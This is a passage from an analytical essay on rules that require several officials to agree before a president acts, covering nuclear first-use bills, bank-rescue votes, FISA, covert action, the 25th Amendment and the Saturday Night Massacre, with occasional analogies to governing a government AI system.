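Markey introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), on 22 January 2025 with six cosponsors. Lieu introduced a House bill of the same name (2025) the next day. The Senate bill bans the use of federal funds for a first strike that Congress has not authorised. It counts a strike as first use unless there has been a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States, its territories or its allies, according to Congress Docket's page on the bill (2025).

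The Senate bill was still in the Foreign Relations Committee in June 2026, and the House bill was still in the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees in May, according to WTFVote's page on the House bill (2025). Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Markey also drafted an amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), to put the same limit into the annual defence bill.

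Congress has been somewhat more willing to object to a war already under way. In June 2026, almost four months after the strikes began, both chambers passed a resolution aimed at restraining Trump on Iran. It had little practical force, judging by the headline of CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). A vote that late is a poor guide to what Congress could do in the hours before a first strike.

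### Other nuclear-armed states

Singh groups the United States with Britain, France and North Korea as the countries that most concentrate the authority to order a nuclear strike in one person. China, India, Israel and Pakistan make the decision more collectively. Russia seems to fall in between, although it is hard to tell exactly who has authority there.

These examples show that a nuclear power can involve several people in a decision to launch without giving up its deterrent. They show less clearly whether any of those people could refuse. In India, for instance, a political council chaired by the prime minister authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but a prime minister normally chooses the ministers who sit on such bodies. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its council has less need to act within minutes than American planners think a president does.

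### Objections to requiring agreement

Opponents worry most about deterrence. Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an enemy who thought American politics would stop the president from acting might take more risks, and that allies who lost confidence in American protection might build their own nuclear weapons. Kehler similarly warned about sending conflicting signals.

All these proposals leave retaliation to the president, so they would not weaken deterrence of a nuclear attack on the United States. They would weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that chemical or biological attacks might bring a nuclear response. Singh argues that under the Markey–Lieu bill a president could not make that threat credibly without an open vote in Congress. But the administration had already privately ruled out using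 nuclear weapons, and analysts still disagree about whether the warning affected Iraq's behaviour. Agreement between two cabinet members could stay secret, so an enemy would still not know whether a first strike had been approved. The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring a vote in Congress than against requiring a second official's consent.

A related fear is that requiring a second official's consent would cause delay. Betts and Waxman reply that their rule would not apply during an enemy attack. The harder case is an attack that seems imminent. Jonas and McWhorter let the president act alone on "convincing evidence" that an enemy plans to launch immediately, but they do not say in their draft who decides whether the evidence is convincing. A president determined to strike would probably claim to have it. The Markey–Lieu bill closes that loophole by letting the president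 act alone only after a confirmed enemy nuclear strike, but the president would then have to wait for Congress even if an enemy missile were visibly being readied.

Deadlock is another concern. The House might authorise a strike while the Senate refused, and Singh expects an enemy to act during the debate. Jonas and McWhorter also reject a role for Congress because there must be "no possibility of gridlock". Yet their own plan requires three people to agree, so one refusal would block a strike. The better reply to the deadlock objection is that a refusal is supposed to stop the United States from starting a nuclear war, and the president would still have conventional forces and the power to retaliate.

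The objection from command authority is partly constitutional, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. McKeon doubted that it was wise to dilute that power by requiring another constitutional officer's formal agreement. Singh answers that under the Betts–Waxman plan the secretary and attorney general would not share the decision, since they would only confirm where the order came from and whether it was legal. This reply is fairly persuasive for certification, but it does not apply to Jonas and McWhorter's proposal, which would give two people a true veto. Jonas and McWhorter accept that a constitutional amendment would be the best way to do that.

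Adding participants also makes leaks more likely. Jonas and McWhorter think partisan members of Congress would be tempted to disclose a planned strike or bargain over it. A smaller group reduces that risk, and the defense secretary and vice president would normally know about the plan anyway. Blair, by contrast, would give congressional leaders more access to war plans before any crisis so that they could object in time.

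Some critics would keep sole authority but improve the advice the president receives. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark asked in the title of a 2019 article whether presidential command over nuclear launch should have limits, and answered, "In a Word, No." Jonas and McWhorter draw from this article an approach in which members of Congress and defence and legal experts would meet with the president in peacetime to work through possible conflicts. The president would remain free to ignore their advice. This could help a president who had never thought seriously about nuclear war, but it would not stop one who had heard the advice and still wanted to strike.

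### Dismissing an official who refuses

A president who cannot get the attorney general's certificate may decide to replace the attorney general. Singh considers this perhaps the most serious objection to requiring concurrence within the executive branch. During a security emergency, the president would have to either give up the strike or fire the official who refused consent. The secretary of defense and the attorney general both need Senate confirmation, so firing one could set off a national crisis, and possibly a constitutional one, just when the country needed to look united.

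Singh replies that the rule is meant to threaten a president with a political crisis. A president who knows that an unwise strike would mean publicly firing senior officials has a reason not to order it. Singh writes that "a political massacre would be infinitely preferable to a nuclear one." In October 1973, two Justice Department leaders refused to dismiss a prosecutor for Nixon. He still got rid of the prosecutor, but the affair permanently weakened his presidency.

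Singh acknowledges that a president could get around the rule. The president could revoke it if it rested on an executive order, or ignore a statute as unconstitutional and risk impeachment. The president could also fill the two posts in advance with personal loyalists, even relatives, who would approve any order. The rule would then still risk a political crisis without seriously restraining the president. Singh wants the Senate to examine nominees for both posts with great care, and on balance still prefers concurrence to the present system.

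The argument is strongest if dismissing the official would hurt the president politically and take a long time, and neither is certain. In the same article, Singh doubts that even an illegal nuclear strike would end a presidency, citing survey research by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. They found that most Americans would support a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was losing many US troops. A president who expects the public to forgive the strike may not much fear its reaction to a dismissal.

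A president who dismissed the attorney general might not have to wait for the Senate to confirm a successor. An acting attorney general can take over the same day, and the Betts and Waxman proposal does not exclude one. If the acting official signed at once, missiles could be in the air before the public heard about the dismissal. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, Nixon had the special prosecutor fired and faced the political consequences later. The prospect of such consequences may restrain a president who thinks ahead, but it will do less to restrain one acting on impulse.

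Even so, a refusal could influence officers before the replacement arrived. Those in the war room and at Strategic Command would know that the attorney general had refused to call the order legal and had lost the job over it. Officers who already had doubts would have a much better reason to hesitate than they have today. If the rule also barred acting officials, as Jonas and McWhorter propose, the president would need someone the Senate had already confirmed to a post named in the rule. The Senate would then have some influence over who could give consent, but only through its vote on the nominee months or years earlier.

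## Statutes that make several officials agree: bank rescues, surveillance and presidential incapacity

Congress has never required a president to get another official's agreement before using nuclear weapons first, but it has adopted consent rules in other fields. The most demanding rules concern failing banks and financial firms. These laws are good evidence that a government can collect several officials' agreement within hours, but weaker evidence of what happens when one of those officials refuses a president.

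### The three keys for seizing a financial firm

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted the government to be able to take over and wind up a large financial firm whose collapse would spread to others, but it did not want one official to decide this alone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a procedure often called the "three keys", which is set out in the U.S. Code section titled *Systemic risk determination*.

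Two of the required approvals are board votes. A written recommendation to seize the firm needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the serving members of the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the central bank, and at least two-thirds of the serving directors of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Both boards can act on their own initiative or at the Treasury secretary's request. Their recommendation must cover eight topics, including the damage a default would do, the chance of a private rescue and why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate.

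The third consent must come from the Treasury secretary, who makes the final determination. The secretary must find, among other things, that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no viable private alternative exists.

The secretary decides "in consultation with the President", who has no formal vote or veto. The president therefore cannot supply the missing votes to seize a firm that the boards consider sound, and could try to prevent a seizure only by dismissing the secretary before the secretary decides.

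Which officials must agree depends on the type of firm. For a broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurance company, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. That office is part of the Treasury, and the Treasury secretary appoints its director, so two of the three required approvals come from the Treasury and the third from the Federal Reserve.

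The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* requires the secretary to ask a federal court in Washington for permission if the company's directors do not consent to the takeover. The court has 24 hours to decide whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial company and is failing or about to fail. If the court does not rule in time, the takeover goes ahead. The secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours of putting the FDIC in charge.

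Both boards need the votes of two-thirds of the members "then serving", not two-thirds of all seats, so a president could weaken the check by dismissing members who object. Suppose that two of five FDIC directors object to a seizure. The other three fall short of two-thirds, so the seizure is blocked. If the president dismisses the two objectors, the remaining three can approve it, and the president doesn't need to appoint replacements unless a quorum rule requires them. A statute that copied this voting rule could close the gap by counting all seats, including empty ones, but vacancies could then block a decision that every serving member supported.

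The officials who must agree also differ in how easily the president can dismiss them. The president can dismiss the Treasury secretary at will, and the FDIC's statute sets no limit on dismissing its directors. Federal law lets the president remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, and in a 2025 order the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case among agencies.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023

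Dodd-Frank's requirement that several officials agree does not apply to insured banks. They fall under a similar rule in an older law, which officials used over one weekend in March 2023.

When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally deal with it in whatever way costs its insurance fund least. It may not protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit if doing so would increase the fund's losses. The systemic-risk exception lifts this restriction if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. According to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the exception requires the approval of two-thirds of the FDIC board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve board. It also requires a determination by the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president.

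California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of Friday, 10 March. It was the country's 16th-largest bank, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Signature Bank in New York was failing too. On Saturday, staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve began working together on a recommendation to use the exception. GAO reconstructed the formal steps on Sunday:

- 1:30 p.m.: the Federal Reserve Board met to approve its recommendation.
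- 5:00 to 5:20 p.m.: the FDIC's directors approved theirs.
- 5:56 p.m.: Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception for both banks.
- 6:15 p.m.: the three agencies announced the decision.

Both boards voted unanimously, and Yellen consulted President Biden that day. The process took about two days, but less than four and a half hours passed between the start of the first board meeting and Yellen's approval. Staff had done most of the work earlier, exchanging drafts and studying how fast depositors were leaving other banks. The votes were quick because both boards already had the same analysis.

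Three institutions agreed on an expensive decision over a weekend, before markets opened on Monday, which helps answer the objection that requiring several officials' consent must cause dangerous delay. But two days is far too long for some orders, such as an instruction to an AI system that is defending a network under attack. The rescue also doesn't show whether officials would resist a president, because the boards, the secretary and the White House all wanted to stop the panic.

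Officials and outside critics still disagree about whether the officials acted too readily. GAO found that the rescue likely helped prevent further instability, but could not establish what would have happened without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the FDIC's loss at $16.7 billion, which the agency is recovering from other banks. The report also raises the possibility that those banks could have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

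The exception's earlier history gives more reason for doubt. Officials invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank that the FDIC had taken over. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had clearly meant the exception for winding up failed banks, yet officials used it to justify two programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones. Requiring three institutions to agree did not keep the power within its original purpose, probably because all three feared the same collapse. Congress narrowed the exception in 2010 and created a separate procedure for future debt guarantees. That procedure again requires the approval of two-thirds of each board and, under the statute on govinfo, the Treasury secretary's written consent.

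### Applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates much of the government's spying inside the United States. It would be among the first laws to consider if a president ordered an agency to let an AI system search Americans' messages.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (text on govinfo), a federal officer who wants to monitor a suspected foreign agent must apply under oath to a judge of a special court. The application must go through two steps inside the executive branch before it reaches the judge.

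A senior national security official must certify that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that obtaining it is a significant purpose of the surveillance, and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. The president's national security adviser can make this certification. The president can also designate Senate-confirmed security or defence officials, and the deputy director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), to make it.

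The attorney general must then find that the application meets the act's requirements and approve it. The act defines "Attorney General" to include an acting attorney general and the deputy, so a president who dismissed the attorney general would not have to wait for a new one. A president would find it harder to bypass the judge, because the chief justice picks the court's members from among sitting federal judges, who have life tenure. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and, if the target is a US person, must also check that the certification is not clearly wrong.

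In an emergency the attorney general can authorise surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. The attorney general's agreement is therefore the only step the government cannot postpone, even though the president can dismiss the attorney general.

FISA also includes an unusual procedure for refusals. The FBI director, the defense secretary, the secretary of state, the director of national intelligence and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) can each ask in writing for the attorney general to personally review an application aimed at a suspected foreign agent. If the attorney general then declines to approve it, he or she must say so in writing and list any changes that would make the application acceptable. The attorney general cannot delegate this decision unless disabled or unavailable. A rule for a government AI system could likewise require officials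 to explain their refusals in writing. A written refusal is harder to misrepresent later, and if the president replaced the official, a record of the official's objections would remain.

Requiring several signatures gives little protection if every signer relies on the same faulty information. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senior FBI and Justice Department officials had signed the applications, and judges had approved all four. In 2024 Congress required applicants to certify that they have told the attorney general, or a designated government lawyer, about anything that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. An official asked to approve a change to an AI system would depend even more on what its engineers disclosed.

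### Covert action needs a signed finding but nobody's consent

Congress chose a much weaker control for covert actions, which are operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president records this in a document called a finding, which must name the agencies taking part and may not authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute.

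The finding must normally be written before the operation begins. If there is no time, someone must record the decision as the president makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. The president must also report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees beforehand. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders and committee heads, and may give it afterwards, with reasons for the delay.

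Neither the committees nor any cabinet member can veto the operation. A CIA director who thinks it foolish can argue or resign, and members of Congress can object in private or try to cut off money for it. But no agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding, and even a junior budget officer can ask whether one exists. The requirement works well against an aide who claims to speak for the president, or a president who would rather not be on record, but it does little to stop a president who is willing to sign.

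Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls FISA and the covert action law "process statutes" in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), meaning that they regulate how the government decides, whatever legal authority it has for the action itself. They define the activity, name the responsible officials and set out the steps to follow. Congress passed both after presidents and agencies had abused their discretion, despite objections that it could not bind the commander in chief. Decades of practice have made both laws a normal part of national security work.

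Rudesill argues that this history supports similar laws on other dangerous capabilities, and the argument applies fairly well to a government AI system. Both statutes are precedents for constraining a president, but the covert action law makes the president sign and report, while FISA makes an operation wait for someone else's approval. Rudesill's draft law on nuclear weapons is closer to the covert action law. It would not require any subordinate's assent, and Rudesill warns that stronger provisions might be more vulnerable on constitutional grounds. Rudesill also acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not settled how much power over covert action and surveillance a president keeps despite these laws.

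### When the defense secretary needs the secretary of state

Congress also uses concurrence to stop one department from acting without another. Under Section 333 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary may train and equip foreign forces for purposes such as counterterrorism, border security and cyber defence, but only if the secretary of state concurs in each programme.

The two secretaries must also plan each programme jointly and coordinate how they carry it out, but the concurrence requirement is what lets the secretary of state stop it. *Appendix 8* of the manual of DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages this aid, still includes the requirement and now calls the defense secretary the secretary of war. The Pentagon must also notify Congress at least 15 days before activities begin.

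This requirement checks the defense secretary, who cannot dismiss the secretary of state, and keeps the military from making foreign policy through its training budget. It is a weak check on the president, who can tell the secretary of state to agree or leave. A similar rule for a government AI system could prevent one agency from repurposing a model without another's knowledge, but it would do little to block an order from the White House.

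### Section 4 of the 25th Amendment

The Constitution contains one rule that lets executive officials act together against a president. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who cannot do the job but will not or cannot say so.

The vice president and a majority (eight) of the 15 heads of the executive departments must sign a declaration that the president "is unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The vice president becomes acting president as soon as they send the declaration to the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate.

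The president can contest this by declaring in writing that no inability exists. The president then resumes power unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads repeat their claim within four days. If they do, Congress must decide within 21 days. If Congress is not in session, it has up to 48 hours to assemble before the 21 days begin. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each chamber agree that the president is unable to serve.

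The vice president must agree and cannot be dismissed by the president, but a president who heard that department heads were collecting signatures could start firing them. Lawyers disagree about whether acting secretaries may vote. If they may, the president could replace opponents with loyal deputies. Firing department heads is harder after the declaration arrives, because the vice president then holds the president's powers. Most scholars think the vice president keeps those powers during the four-day wait, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

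The officials have an advantage because they can agree in private and act before the president knows. Under an ordinary consent requirement, such as when a president must ask the attorney general to approve an order, the president learns of a refusal at once and can respond to it.

The amendment partly remedies the weak position of the department heads by letting Congress create another body to act in their place. Congress could fill that body with people the president cannot dismiss. It has never created one, and the vice president would still have to agree.

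Nobody has used Section 4 to remove a president from power. On 12 January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the House voted 223 to 205 to urge Vice President Mike Pence to invoke it against Trump. Pence refused in a letter the same day, writing that the amendment was meant for incapacity and that using it then would set a terrible precedent. Fear of dismissal does not explain his decision, because Trump could not have fired him.

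### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must agree | To what | How fast | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank keys | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards, then the Treasury secretary | Seizing a failing financial firm | No deadline for the votes; 24 hours for a court if the firm objects | Secretary: yes. FDIC directors: no statutory protection. Federal Reserve governors: only for cause, by statute |
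| Systemic-risk exception | The same boards and secretary | Waiving the least-cost rule for a failed bank | About two days in 2023 | Same as above |
| FISA | A certifying official, the attorney general and a judge | An application to monitor a target | No fixed time; in an emergency, surveillance can start up to seven days before the application | Officials: yes. Judge: no |
| Covert action law | Nobody besides the president | Not applicable | Written finding within 48 hours in an emergency | Not applicable |
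| Section 333 | Secretary of state | A defense secretary's programme for foreign forces | No deadline for concurrence; 15 days' notice to Congress | Yes |
| 25th Amendment, Section 4 | Vice president and a majority of department heads | Declaring the president unable to serve | Immediate; a contested case can take more than three weeks | Vice president: no. Department heads: yes |

The entries on dismissal describe the statutes and the Constitution, and *Trump v. Slaughter* affects how far courts will enforce the statutory limits.

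### Recorded refusals

There is no well-known case of a board or a Treasury secretary formally refusing to use the bank rules, or of a secretary of state formally refusing a Section 333 programme. Officials may still have disagreed. Staff normally settle disputes before anyone asks for a vote or signature, so a proposal that would fail may be dropped before then.

A clearer example of a refusal arose under FISA in 1997, when the FBI wanted to monitor Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory whom it suspected of spying for China. Justice Department lawyers thought the evidence was too weak and would not send the application to the court. The FBI appealed to Attorney General Janet Reno, who passed the matter to a subordinate, and the refusal stood. A later Justice Department review concluded that the application should have gone forward. Congress responded to the case in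 2000 by adding the rules on personal review and written refusals. The Justice Department had blocked the FBI in this case, but it had not defied a president.

The nearest case of an official refusing a president happened outside FISA. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised a secret surveillance programme without the court orders that FISA normally requires. He renewed it every few weeks, and each time the attorney general signed to certify that the order was lawful, although no statute required that signature.

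In March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital and his deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general. Comey refused to sign the renewal of the surveillance programme because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that part of it was illegal. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the programme, with the White House counsel signing in the attorney general's place.

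Bush had created the signature requirement himself, so he could change who signed without dismissing anyone. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials then prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller the following day, agreed to let the Justice Department fix the programme's legal problems, and soon stopped part of the collection. The refusal to sign had delayed the programme by less than a day, but the prospect of mass resignations led Bush to change it.

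## The Saturday Night Massacre, October 1973

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon wanted the Justice Department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general refused. Unlike President Bush, who gave way in 2004 before any of his officials resigned, Nixon turned to the department's third-ranking official, who dismissed Cox the same evening. The press soon named the episode the Saturday Night Massacre. Nixon resigned within ten months, and people still disagree about whether the refusals succeeded.

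### Why Nixon needed the attorney general

In June 1972, agents of Nixon's re-election committee broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington. By the following spring, White House staff were under suspicion and the attorney general had resigned. Nixon nominated Elliot Richardson to replace him. William Ruckelshaus recalled in *Remembering Watergate* (2009) that the Senate would confirm Richardson only if he backed Cox, a Harvard law professor, as special prosecutor. Ruckelshaus became Richardson's deputy that September.

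Richardson and Cox agreed on terms that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, and the Justice Department issued them as a regulation. Cox could investigate allegations against the president and decide whether to contest claims of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. The attorney general would not "countermand or interfere with" Cox's decisions and would remove him only for "extraordinary improprieties".

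The power to dismiss Cox belonged to the attorney general, who had appointed him. In *Nader v. Bork*, federal judge Gesell (1973) later explained that Cox did not serve at the president's pleasure. Congress had let the attorney general hire Cox and set the terms of his employment, and Richardson had used that power to issue a regulation limiting his own freedom to fire Cox. Nixon might have claimed a constitutional right to dismiss Cox himself, but he avoided that dispute by ordering subordinates to do it. The regulation did not formally require the attorney general to consent to a presidential order, but it had much the same effect in practice, because Cox kept his job until someone with the attorney general's powers signed a letter dismissing him.

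Richardson had also given the Senate his word. In his resignation letter, which the White House released with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973), Richardson wrote that he could not carry out the order in light of "these firm and repeated commitments". Ruckelshaus had endorsed the same terms at his own confirmation. Solicitor General Robert Bork, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, had made no such promise.

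### The week before

In July 1973 a former White House official revealed that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations. Cox subpoenaed recordings of nine of them, and on 12 October an appeals court ordered Nixon to give them to a judge for review. Nixon had until Friday 19 October to appeal to the Supreme Court. Instead, he offered a compromise in which John Stennis, a Democratic senator, would listen to the tapes and verify a written summary, and Cox would ask for no more recordings. Cox objected that a court would probably not accept edited summaries as evidence and that he could not investigate properly if he agreed to request no more recordings.

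*Too Many Nice Guys* (Koncewicz, 2014), a history based partly on Richardson's papers, describes a White House meeting on the Thursday. Everyone there except Richardson agreed that Nixon should fire Cox if Cox rejected the offer, and they expected little public reaction.

Richardson returned on Friday morning with a resignation letter in his pocket but did not hand it over. He left without saying clearly whether he would tell Cox to stop seeking tapes. Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, later claimed that Richardson had seemed to support the plan. Leonard Garment, one of Nixon's lawyers, said in 2007 that those present "heard what we wanted to hear". Richardson's aides were dismayed that he had not objected, and they persuaded him to make his opposition clear. That afternoon he told Haig the plan was unwise. By then the White House had some reason to think it could convince him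 to accept the plan.

That evening Nixon ordered Richardson in writing to tell Cox to stop seeking tapes through the courts. Richardson read Cox the letter over the telephone but said he was not giving him the order.

### Saturday 20 October

Richardson spent Saturday morning writing to Nixon to object. Cox then defended his position at a press conference that lasted nearly an hour and reached millions of television viewers. Soon afterwards Haig called Richardson and told him to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and asked to see the president.

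Before Richardson left, he met Ruckelshaus and Bork while staff checked who would run the department if its top two officials departed. All three were surprised to learn that it would be Bork. Ruckelshaus said he would also refuse to fire Cox.

Richardson went to the White House at about 3:20 p.m. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel two weeks earlier, and Haig argued that a resignation would weaken the United States during the war. He also hinted at White House support if Richardson ran for president in 1976. Nixon told Richardson he was putting his personal commitments ahead of the public interest. Richardson replied that he believed his resignation was in the public interest.

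Ruckelshaus recalled that Richardson was back before 5 p.m. and had begun describing the meeting when Haig telephoned again, this time for Ruckelshaus. Ruckelshaus said that Cox had done nothing wrong. Haig reminded him that the order came from his commander in chief, and suggested that he fire Cox now and resign the next week if he still felt troubled. Ruckelshaus offered to delay his resignation for a week if Nixon would delay the order. Haig asked whether Bork was around. Ruckelshaus went upstairs and told Bork he had a call, and Bork went down to the telephone and agreed to dismiss Cox.

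The White House sent a car for Bork, with two of Nixon's lawyers in it. Bork's two-sentence letter to Cox made no accusation against him. In it, Bork said he had taken over as acting attorney general and was discharging Cox "as instructed by the President".

Ruckelshaus remembered the White House announcing at 8 p.m. that Richardson had resigned and that Nixon had fired Ruckelshaus. Richardson had set out to see Nixon less than five hours earlier. Ruckelshaus had submitted a resignation letter, but Haig advised Nixon to fire him instead, partly because Haig did not want him to go home to Indiana and run for the Senate. FBI agents occupied the offices of the prosecutor, the attorney general and the deputy attorney general on White House orders.

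### Why Bork complied and stayed

Bork believed that the president had the power to dismiss Cox and that he was only carrying out the president's decision. According to Koncewicz, Bork also thought Cox's press conference was entirely inappropriate. He planned to resign after signing the letter because he did not want to look like an "apparatchik".

Ruckelshaus recalled that he and Richardson, who had both refused to carry out the order, urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed it, because they were "frankly worried about the stability of the government". Bork, as solicitor general, was last in the department's line of succession. They feared that if he also refused, Nixon would put someone from the White House in charge and many more officials would leave. Richardson also persuaded Bork to stay on, telling him that the department needed continuity.

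That evening Nixon promised Bork the next Supreme Court vacancy. Bork later wrote that he doubted Nixon could get anyone confirmed, least of all the man who had fired Cox. Bork had agreed to fire Cox before Nixon made the offer, so the offer does not explain his decision.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus treated refusal as a matter of personal honour. Each had made a promise and kept it by leaving office. They did not try to make the order impossible to carry out. Justice Department officials came closer to doing that in January 2021, when they threatened to resign together. Nobody knows how long Cox would have lasted if Bork had joined Richardson and Ruckelshaus, and Ruckelshaus himself thought the outcome unclear.

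### The public reaction

The three television networks interrupted their programmes that night. In an NBC poll, 75% of respondents opposed the dismissal, and Nixon's approval in the Gallup poll fell from 38% in August to 27%. Koncewicz counts more than 300,000 telegrams to Congress and the White House, ten times the normal traffic, most of them demanding impeachment.

Nixon reversed himself on Tuesday 23 October and said he would hand over the nine recordings. His lawyers later admitted that two of the conversations had never been recorded and that the tape of another had an 18½-minute gap. A panel of experts concluded that someone had erased that section deliberately.

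The Watergate Special Prosecution Force, Cox's office, described in its 1975 report how the investigation survived. Bork moved the staff into the Justice Department's Criminal Division and promised that the White House would not interfere. The staff were angry but decided to keep working, and resumed grand jury sessions that Tuesday. At their request, a judge restricted access to the office's files and barred anyone from removing them. On 1 November Bork announced Leon Jaworski as the new special prosecutor. Jaworski took office on 5 November, 16 days after Cox's dismissal.

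Members of the House had meanwhile introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon, citing the dismissal among other grounds. In February 1974 the House authorised its Judiciary Committee to investigate, and in July the committee adopted three articles of impeachment.

### Nader v. Bork

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress sued Bork. Gesell ruled on 14 November that the members had standing but Nader did not. He declared the dismissal illegal because the regulation had the force of law while it was in effect, and Bork's lawyers conceded that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety.

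Bork also argued that even if the original letter had not ended Cox's job, abolishing the special prosecutor's office had. He had abolished it on 23 October, with effect from 21 October. Gesell rejected the argument for two reasons. Under the regulation, the prosecutor was to continue until he judged his work complete or agreed on an end date with the attorney general, so the attorney general could not abolish the office without the prosecutor's consent. Bork had also restored the office within three weeks under nearly identical rules, so Gesell found that the abolition was "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

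The ruling changed little in practice. Cox had gone back to Harvard and had not asked for his job, so Gesell refused to reinstate him. An appeals court later vacated the decision as moot, leaving it without force as precedent. Gesell had also held that Richardson's promises to the Senate had no legal effect, whatever their moral or political weight. He wrote that Congress could pass a law if it wanted to protect a prosecutor.

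Congress considered several bills, including some that would have let judges appoint the prosecutor. It dropped the idea once Jaworski took office, so his protection, like Cox's, depended on a regulation.

### The consent of eight congressional leaders

Bork's new regulation, dated 2 November 1973, repeated almost all of Cox's terms and added one. Jaworski could not be fired, even for an extraordinary impropriety, unless the president first consulted eight members of Congress and found that "their consensus is in accord with his proposed action". The eight were the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairman and senior minority member of each judiciary committee.

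The regulation used the word "consulting", but it was a concurrence rule because Nixon also needed the leaders' agreement. It was also better protected than the arrangement it replaced. Nixon could accept Richardson's resignation and fire Ruckelshaus on the same day, but he had no power to dismiss a member of Congress. The eight leaders were four Democrats and four Republicans, so he could not get a consensus from his own party alone.

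The regulation did not define "consensus", so it was unclear whether one objector could block a dismissal or whether most of the eight had to object. It required no written answers and set no deadline. The president also judged for himself what the leaders thought, though any of them could have contradicted him in public.

Within weeks, a more serious gap appeared in the rule. As first written, it might have covered only dismissal, which would have let Nixon leave Jaworski in office and take away his cases. On 19 November Bork extended the rule to cover any limit on the prosecutor's jurisdiction. He told Jaworski that the drafter had used ambiguous wording by mistake. A rule for a government AI system would need to avoid a similar gap. If it required officials' consent to remove a limit on surveillance, for example, a president might leave that limit in place and move the work to a system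 without one.

The regulation could also be revoked. Bork had abolished Cox's office with a single order, and a later attorney general might have tried the same with Jaworski's. Nixon had promised not to use his constitutional powers to limit Jaworski's independence, but that promise was political rather than legal. A statute containing the same rule would have raised a different problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give itself a role in removing officials who execute the law, except by impeachment.

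Nixon never tried to dismiss Jaworski, so nobody learned whether the eight would have held firm.

### What the Supreme Court said about the regulation

In April 1974 Jaworski obtained a subpoena for recordings and documents relating to 64 more conversations. Nixon's lawyers replied that a prosecutor who worked for the executive branch could not take the president to court. Jaworski at once reported this challenge to the chairmen of both judiciary committees, as he had promised when he took the job. The Senate committee backed him the next day, and the new attorney general, William Saxbe, promised to support his independence.

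The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Nixon on 24 July, in *United States v. Nixon*. It relied on the regulation to reject the argument that the dispute was an internal matter for the president to settle. As Verdict's *A Summary and Analysis of the Nixon Tapes Case* (2017) explains, the regulation had given Jaworski the specific power to contest executive privilege. The Court held that while the regulation remained in force, "the Executive Branch is bound by it".

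The Court also acknowledged that an attorney general could, in theory, amend or revoke the regulation, but nobody had done so. The ruling therefore means that a president must obey an executive branch rule until someone properly changes it, which could happen the next day. *Nixon, United States v. 418 U.S. 683 (1974)*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the Court's reasoning about the regulation's guarantee of independence "dubious". *Enforcing Subpoenas*, by two Yale law professors, takes the opposite view and calls the regulation both law and a "solemn political commitment". The political commitment probably did more to keep the regulation in place, because revoking it after October 1973 would have been politically disastrous, even though it was legally simple.

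Jaworski's case differed from Cox's mostly in timing. Cox's regulation had the same legal force, but no court considered it until after he was fired. Jaworski was still in office and already before a judge when Nixon challenged his authority.

Nixon complied with the ruling. On 5 August he released transcripts showing that, six days after the break-in, he had ordered steps to hide his aides' involvement from the FBI. He resigned on 9 August.

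### Whether the refusals worked

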